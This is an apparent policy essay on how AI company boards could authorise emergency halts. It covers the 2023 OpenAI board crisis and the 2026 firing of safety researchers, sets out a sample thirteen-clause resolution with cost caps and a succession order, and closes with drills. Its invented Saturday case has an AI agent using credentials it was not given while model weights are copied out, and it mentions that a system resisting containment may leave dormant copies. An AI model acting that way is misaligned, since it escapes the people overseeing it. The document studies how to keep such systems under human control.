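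The board had the legal power to fire Altman, and he lost his job the day the directors voted. But they could not keep the company together without him. They had prepared little for replacing him, and one option that came up was a merger with a competitor. According to Drew, a reporter at The Information, Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had initially been excited about merging with OpenAI. The deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the combined company.

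The case is a severe test, because dismissing a popular founder is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Hundreds of employees would probably not threaten to resign over a restarted cluster or a week's delay to a release. The crisis is also little guide to how staff would react to evidence of a serious danger, because the directors presented none. A board that could show employees a record of what happened and why it acted might keep more of them on its side.

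Even so, a chief executive who has seen this episode may doubt that the board would dare to dismiss anyone for misusing emergency authority. Directors need smaller penalties that they can credibly impose, such as withdrawing the authority or requiring a second signature while the executive stays in the job. A rival ready to take over as chief executive would also make the threat of dismissal more believable.

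OpenAI's employees had so much influence in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. If AI agents took over most of the work, a threat to resign would matter less. That could help a board that wanted to remove a popular executive, but if the agents took orders only from the chief executive's office, it would help the executive instead.

### How directors hear from staff

OpenAI's board in 2023 included a senior insider who was willing to write down his concerns. Most boards have to rely on employees to come forward, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees would.

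OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

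The researchers told NPR that OpenAI's reasons for the firings were pretexts, which OpenAI denies (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

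OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, particularly details of security weaknesses. OpenAI may also have enforced a real policy in a way that frightened people who had done nothing wrong.

The fear can do damage whichever account is correct. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and others warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They argue that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". An employee who is unsure has a strong reason to say nothing, especially in an emergency, when there is no time to ask a lawyer.

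The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, so the researchers reached directors without going through management. But they wrote it after losing their jobs, when they had much less at risk. For the board to learn of problems in time, people who still work at the company must be willing to contact it. The committee could help by examining the investigation itself and telling staff what the policy allows, without revealing confidential details.

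A company can give employees more freedom to contact directors than to contact outsiders, because directors already owe the company a duty of confidentiality. In the invented case, suppose the chief executive tells the board on Saturday evening that the copying stopped at 02:00, but an engineer has a log showing that it continued until 04:00. If the engineer doesn't know whether employees may send it straight to a director, the board may well vote to restart the cluster without seeing the log.

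## What would a workable board resolution contain?

The engineer with the conflicting log could act at once if the board had already allowed any employee to send records of an emergency straight to a director. That permission belongs in the same resolution as the chief executive's power to halt the cluster. The sample wording below is an illustration, not established practice, and its figures are invented. A real board would need legal advice and its own figures.

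The sample assumes a board of five, made up of the chief executive and four directors from outside management. Two of the four are on call each week as a standby committee, and the other two are their alternates. The committee can decide as soon as two of these directors are on the phone. Anthropic already has a board committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models, as Sharma notes, and a similar committee could take on this role.

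### Triggers

> Clause 1. An emergency exists when an officer has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone or something is copying model weights without permission, that an AI system is using access the company did not give it, or that a company system is harming an outsider. An emergency also exists when a public authority demands action before the board could meet. Any other event is an emergency only if a standby director agrees that the danger is comparable and that the response cannot wait.

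Suspicion is a low standard of evidence. It suits a halt because a mistaken halt does relatively little harm and the officer may have only minutes to decide.

A board could instead limit the power to times when the board cannot meet. SamCERA's *Authorization for the Chief Executive Officer to Take Action* (2023), a resolution from San Mateo County's pension fund, lets the chief executive make urgent decisions during a declared emergency only if board members cannot safely attend a meeting. The chief executive must also consult the chair or vice chair. Like AnaptysBio's emergency bylaw, such a power would not help in the invented case.

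A list of triggers can lead to arguments about whether an event fits it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over whether events have crossed a threshold can block action. They are writing about governments, but executives could have the same disagreement.

Numerical thresholds help the staff on duty. They might have to call the chief executive when an unexplained transfer reaches 1% of a model's size, and could treat 5% as grounds for a halt. For a hypothetical government AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that stop development.

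### Permitted and excluded actions

> Clause 2. One officer may halt or restrict any training run, test, AI agent or released model, cancel credentials, disconnect networks and shut down computers. The officer may also give investigators supervised access that the company can withdraw. If a narrower step that would work as well is immediately apparent, the officer must take it. On-call staff keep their ordinary power to stop a suspicious test.

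The list is long because switching off one thing may not stop an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places to interrupt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If staff stop the model from answering, the agent's program may keep running, and instructions it has already sent may still take effect. An officer with authority over only "the cluster" might need to reach a director for approval before disconnecting a server elsewhere.

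The main alternative, dual approval, would slow the halt. But under the single-officer rule, an impostor has to imitate only one person. Perez warns that outsiders can take control of a system that obeys anyone who asks plausibly. Staff should therefore confirm the order by calling the officer back on a registered number, without reopening the decision. No AI agent should help check the order or carry it out.

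> Clause 3. Only the full board may publish or sell model weights, release a model ahead of schedule or permanently delete one. Suspending a safeguard or sharing a model privately with outside defenders requires the chief executive, the head of security and a standby director to agree, based on evidence from two independent sources. Their permission lapses after 12 hours. Only the standby committee or the board may restart what an officer has halted.

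If the resolution bans executives from publishing a model without board approval, even in an emergency, they could still share it privately with defenders. That would probably give defenders most of the benefit, and the company could still cut off their access if it kept the model on its own computers. Some boards might prefer to let an executive publish a model when nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, since the board might be out of reach at the time.

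A delay could make deletion safer. Perez suggests building a delay into irreversible steps, for example by keeping deleted material recoverable for a time. With a 30-day delay, an officer could remove a dangerous model from use overnight and leave the directors to decide whether to destroy it permanently.

### Money and time

> Clause 4. In any 90 days, officers may commit up to $2 million in cash under this resolution. They may cause total costs of up to $55 million, counting cash, lost revenue, refunds, penalties and cancelled contracts at rates the finance chief has set in advance. Officers need the standby committee's consent to exceed either limit. Reaching the $55 million limit does not automatically restart anything officers have stopped.

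A cap on cash spending alone would be simpler, but an officer could then withdraw the company's main product for weeks without reaching the cap. The larger figure is based on the cost of a halt that lasts until the board can vote and staff can restart the cluster.

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Halt of 30 hours until the vote and 10 hours to restart, at $1.2 million an hour | $48 million |
| Refunds, penalties and cancelled contracts | $5 million |
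| Emergency purchases | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$55 million** |

The finance chief would then compare the total with the company's forecast for a long pause. If the company could not afford $55 million, lowering the cap would not help, because dealing with a theft would take just as long.

Lost revenue grows every hour that a halt lasts, so a strict cap that counted it could force the company to restart while the theft was still under way. The $2 million is therefore a strict limit, while reaching $55 million requires the directors to decide whether to continue the halt.

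> Clause 5. An officer may use this power for 30 hours after the first action. The officer needs the standby committee's consent to use it for longer or again for the same cause, except to stop ongoing harm.

A thirty-hour limit allows 24 hours' notice of a board meeting and six more hours to reach the directors and prepare the facts. A fixed limit also keeps the officer who holds the power from deciding when it ends, as they would if it lasted until the danger had passed. Because an attack may outlast any fixed limit, the resolution includes the exception for halts.

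### Notice, succession and records

> Clause 6. The officer must phone both standby directors within one hour of acting, and write to every director within two. The company's systems must also send the standby directors an automatic alert that no officer can switch off. The officer must send updates every four hours, including anything staff do not understand. Any employee may send records of the emergency directly to a standby director.

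Public bodies usually require a report at the next meeting, which would be far too slow for directors who may have to decide on a restart the same day. But early notice takes responders away from their work and gives directors facts that may turn out to be wrong. A short first message and a company secretary who handles the calls would limit the interruption.

A dedicated channel can deliver urgent messages much faster. The US government set up a system called CRITIC in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report that delivery times fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the system's first year. By 1979 the system sent each message to all its recipients at once and gave it priority over other traffic.

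> Clause 7. The chief executive acts first. If the chief executive does not answer within ten minutes, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the chief executive caused or concealed the event, the power passes to the head of security, then the finance chief, then the senior engineer on duty. A successor may use only clauses 2 and 4, and must immediately tell a standby director why the power passed.

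In Lancaster County, Nebraska, the power to declare a local emergency passes from the board's chair to the vice chair, and then to any commissioner, after "reasonable attempts" to contact the first two (Lancaster County 2019). A ten-minute limit is cruder than this standard but easier to apply at night. There is some precedent for ending the list with an engineer, since California's refinery rules already require employers to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order a shutdown, as Perez notes.

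A head of security could falsely accuse the chief executive to take over. The standby committee could return the power within the hour, and in the meantime the successor could not release anything or suspend a safeguard. Waiting for the board to choose a successor would prevent this abuse, but it would leave nobody in charge if the chief executive really were the thief.

> Clause 8. Staff must preserve model weights, logs, messages and the officer's written reasons. They must copy the logs, messages and reasons to storage that neither the officers nor any AI agent can alter. If saving a record would delay a halt by more than two minutes, staff must halt first.

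A workable resolution would include a clause on preserving evidence, which many companies would otherwise leave to their ordinary record-keeping rules. The clause is needed because a shutdown can destroy evidence. Perez points out that cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve weights and system measurements when the government orders a stop. Copying the weights would give a thief another target, so the clause lets staff secure the originals where they are.

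### The board's vote

> Clause 9. The board must meet and vote within 30 hours of the first action. Anyone who used the power may answer questions but may not vote. The directors vote separately on whether the officer acted reasonably given what was known at the time, whether each action should continue, and whether to ratify each action. If a vote is tied, a halt stays in place and an expansive action ends.

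A vote at the next regular meeting would give the directors more facts, but the cluster might sit idle for weeks. The early vote on the officer's judgement is therefore provisional, and the directors can revise it after the independent review. They should also record their own conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to show in their minutes that directors discussed a problem, asked questions and directed action, because liability often depends on what they did once the problem surfaced.

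### If the board does not vote

> Clause 10. If the board has not voted by the deadline, halts continue and expansive actions end. The company secretary must call a meeting every day until the board votes. The standby committee may restart systems in stages once it has evidence that the danger has passed. Until then, the head of security must confirm every 12 hours that halted systems remain secure.

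A waived safeguard should clearly return if the directors fail to renew the waiver. It is harder to decide whether a halt should also end without renewal. If it continues by default, one officer's decision at 02:00 and a missed quorum could keep the company's largest cluster off for days. A long halt can also do harm that continues after it ends. After the American government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, rigs left the area and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

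Perez recommends that government orders to interrupt AI systems expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. That makes sense when a company cannot lift the order itself. Under the board resolution, the directors who would bear the blame for a needless halt can end it at any meeting by a simple majority.

Older safety rules mostly favour staying stopped. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, crews warned approaching trains with small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019, they set no date for the aircraft to return. Airlines could fly them again after making the required repairs, even if the accident investigations were unfinished.

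Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a reason specific to AI. If people relax containment before removing the threat, they recreate the conditions they started with, and a system working against them may have left dormant copies elsewhere. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher favours automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. The paper concerns catastrophes much larger than the Saturday theft, but staff on Saturday would not yet know whether the AI agent had malfunctioned or was evading them.

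The strongest reason for the default is that a missed deadline or an absent director is not evidence that the danger has gone. With the figures used earlier, another day's halt costs about $29 million, while another day of theft would do $96 million of harm. Staying halted is therefore better if the chance that the theft would resume is above about 30%. An investigator's findings might change that chance, so the standby committee needs the power to end the halt if the evidence supports it.

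The committee can restrict some work on a model without stopping all of it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued development.

A public product that hospitals depend on needs a different default. The board should approve a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model or a restricted service, for staff to switch to when they withdraw the main model. The main model would then stay offline, and hospitals would still have a service to use.

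Someone also has to keep checking that a halted system stays halted. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec without setting enough hand brakes to hold it. Firefighters dealing with a fire in the locomotive later shut the engine down, so nothing was supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. A halted AI agent may likewise start acting again if it has scheduled tasks or passwords that still work elsewhere.

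### Review, protection and expiry

> Clause 11. Within 30 days, a reviewer who took no part in the response must report to the outside directors on each use of this power, and on each trigger that someone noticed but nobody acted on.

If only the halts were reviewed, executives would learn that doing nothing attracts less attention. The company could let management decide which events deserve a review, as OpenAI's incident plan does, but management might skip the embarrassing ones. Outside reviews are expensive, and people suing the company may try to obtain them. The standby committee could accept a two-page review of a minor event.

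> Clause 12. The company will not reduce anyone's pay or bonus because a good-faith halt cost it revenue, and will pay that person's legal costs as far as the law allows. The same protection covers employees who contact a standby director. It does not cover anyone who falsified or withheld records.

An ordinary promise to pay legal costs would leave an executive's bonus at risk, and the bonus may worry them more at 02:00. The pay protection clause could protect a careless officer who halts too readily, but the board can still withdraw that officer's authority or dismiss them for poor judgement, and too many halts are easier to notice than too few. By design, the clause does not cover decisions to keep a system running.

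> Clause 13. The board may change or revoke this resolution at any time. It expires after 12 months unless the board renews it after seeing the results of a drill.

Automatic expiry is stricter than a review date, but the chief executive would lose emergency power if the board forgot to renew the resolution. The board can reduce that risk by setting the expiry for the day after a regular meeting. If the resolution did lapse, on-call staff could still stop suspicious tests, because their ordinary power does not come from it.

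### The Saturday case, hour by hour

| Time | What happens | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:50 | The engineer on duty sees an unexplained transfer and an AI agent using the wrong credentials, and calls the chief executive | 1 |
| 02:00 | The chief executive halts the cluster and cancels the agent's credentials. Staff call back to confirm the order. The standby directors receive an automatic alert | 2, 6 |
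| 02:20 | One standby director answers the phone. The other does not, so the secretary reaches an alternate at 02:40 | 6 |
| 03:00 | A forensics firm asks for $5 million. The chief executive can commit only $2 million | 4 |
| 03:10 | The chief executive signs a one-week contract for $900,000, with no option to extend it, and asks the committee for the rest | 2, 4 |
| 03:30 | The two directors join a call. They ask for a second firm's price before they approve any more | 4 |
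| 04:00 | All five directors have written notice of the halt and of a meeting at 20:00 | 6, 9 |
| 09:00 | The engineer sends a standby director a log showing that copying continued until 04:00, through a storage server outside the cluster | 6 |
| 14:00 | The chief executive asks to restart half the cluster to meet a customer's deadline. The committee refuses, because nobody has explained the second route | 3 |
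| 20:00 | All five directors join the board meeting. The halt and the contract have cost $22.5 million so far | 4, 9 |

The cash limit prevents the chief executive from committing the company to the full $5 million at 03:00. The investigation starts ten minutes after the firm names its price, and two directors question the rest of the bill while the company can still refuse to pay it. In the earlier version of the case, the executive signed the contract, and the board had to decide that evening whether to ratify it.

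The chief executive tells the board that the copying stopped at 02:00, and believes this because the copying did stop inside the cluster. A standby director then presents the engineer's log. The chief executive answers questions but does not vote.

The four outside directors first agree unanimously that the halt was reasonable given what the chief executive knew at 02:00. They split 2–2 on a motion to restart the whole cluster, so it stays off. They then vote 4–0 to restart one isolated section on Sunday, once staff have closed the route through the storage server and checked the machines for intruders.

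Finally, they ratify the halt and the $900,000 contract 4–0, although both already bound the company. If only two directors had joined the call, the board would have had no quorum, the cluster would have stayed off after the 08:00 Sunday deadline, and the secretary would have called another meeting.

### Rehearsing the resolution

A resolution gives people permission to stop a system, but they may still lack the means. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle, but a technical element was missing in 30 and legal authority in five. Most of the 35 involved vehicles, robots or software agents, and Perez calls this breakdown exploratory. A board should still find out whether its officers can carry out clause 2.

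The simplest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented emergency. In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, Brown (2026) recommends that exercises designed for AI test the triggers for telling senior people, how the board's committee decides, and whether the company has the documents it would need. The directors could work through the Saturday case in two hours. In one version the chief executive would be unreachable, and in another the evidence would implicate the chief executive. A third version should be a false alarm, so that participants do not conclude that halting is always right.

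It helps if executives and engineers practise together, because each group usually knows something the other doesn't. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes a seven-hour exercise for organisations with little cybersecurity experience. A strategic team and a technical team have to coordinate while the organisers adapt events to what participants do. Its lessons come from 28 exercises with two to 30 people. An AI company could put its directors in one room and its engineers in another, and give the conflicting log only to the engineers.

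A live drill follows the discussion. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post on risk management, advises companies to document who can disable each important system, how long disabling it takes and what else breaks as a result. Staff could halt a small part of the cluster without warning, then restart it and time both steps. They should also check whether the automatic alert reached the directors and whether someone who was absent could judge the decision from the written record.

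There is little evidence that exercises improve real responses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of research on health emergencies, found that ten of its 15 articles described and evaluated a single exercise. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* found too little research to tell which ways of assessing an exercise work best. The main reason to run drills is therefore that they expose faults a company can fix, such as a phone number that no longer works, whether or not they improve anyone's judgement.

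Two examples in Perez's article suggest that practice or reminders may matter when people already have permission to stop. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of such cases. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign worked, but reminding night staff that they may stop a test takes very little effort.

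The directors should see the measured times before they renew the resolution. If staff needed 50 minutes to halt part of the cluster, the company has to fix its controls, because rewording clause 2 would not make the halt faster.
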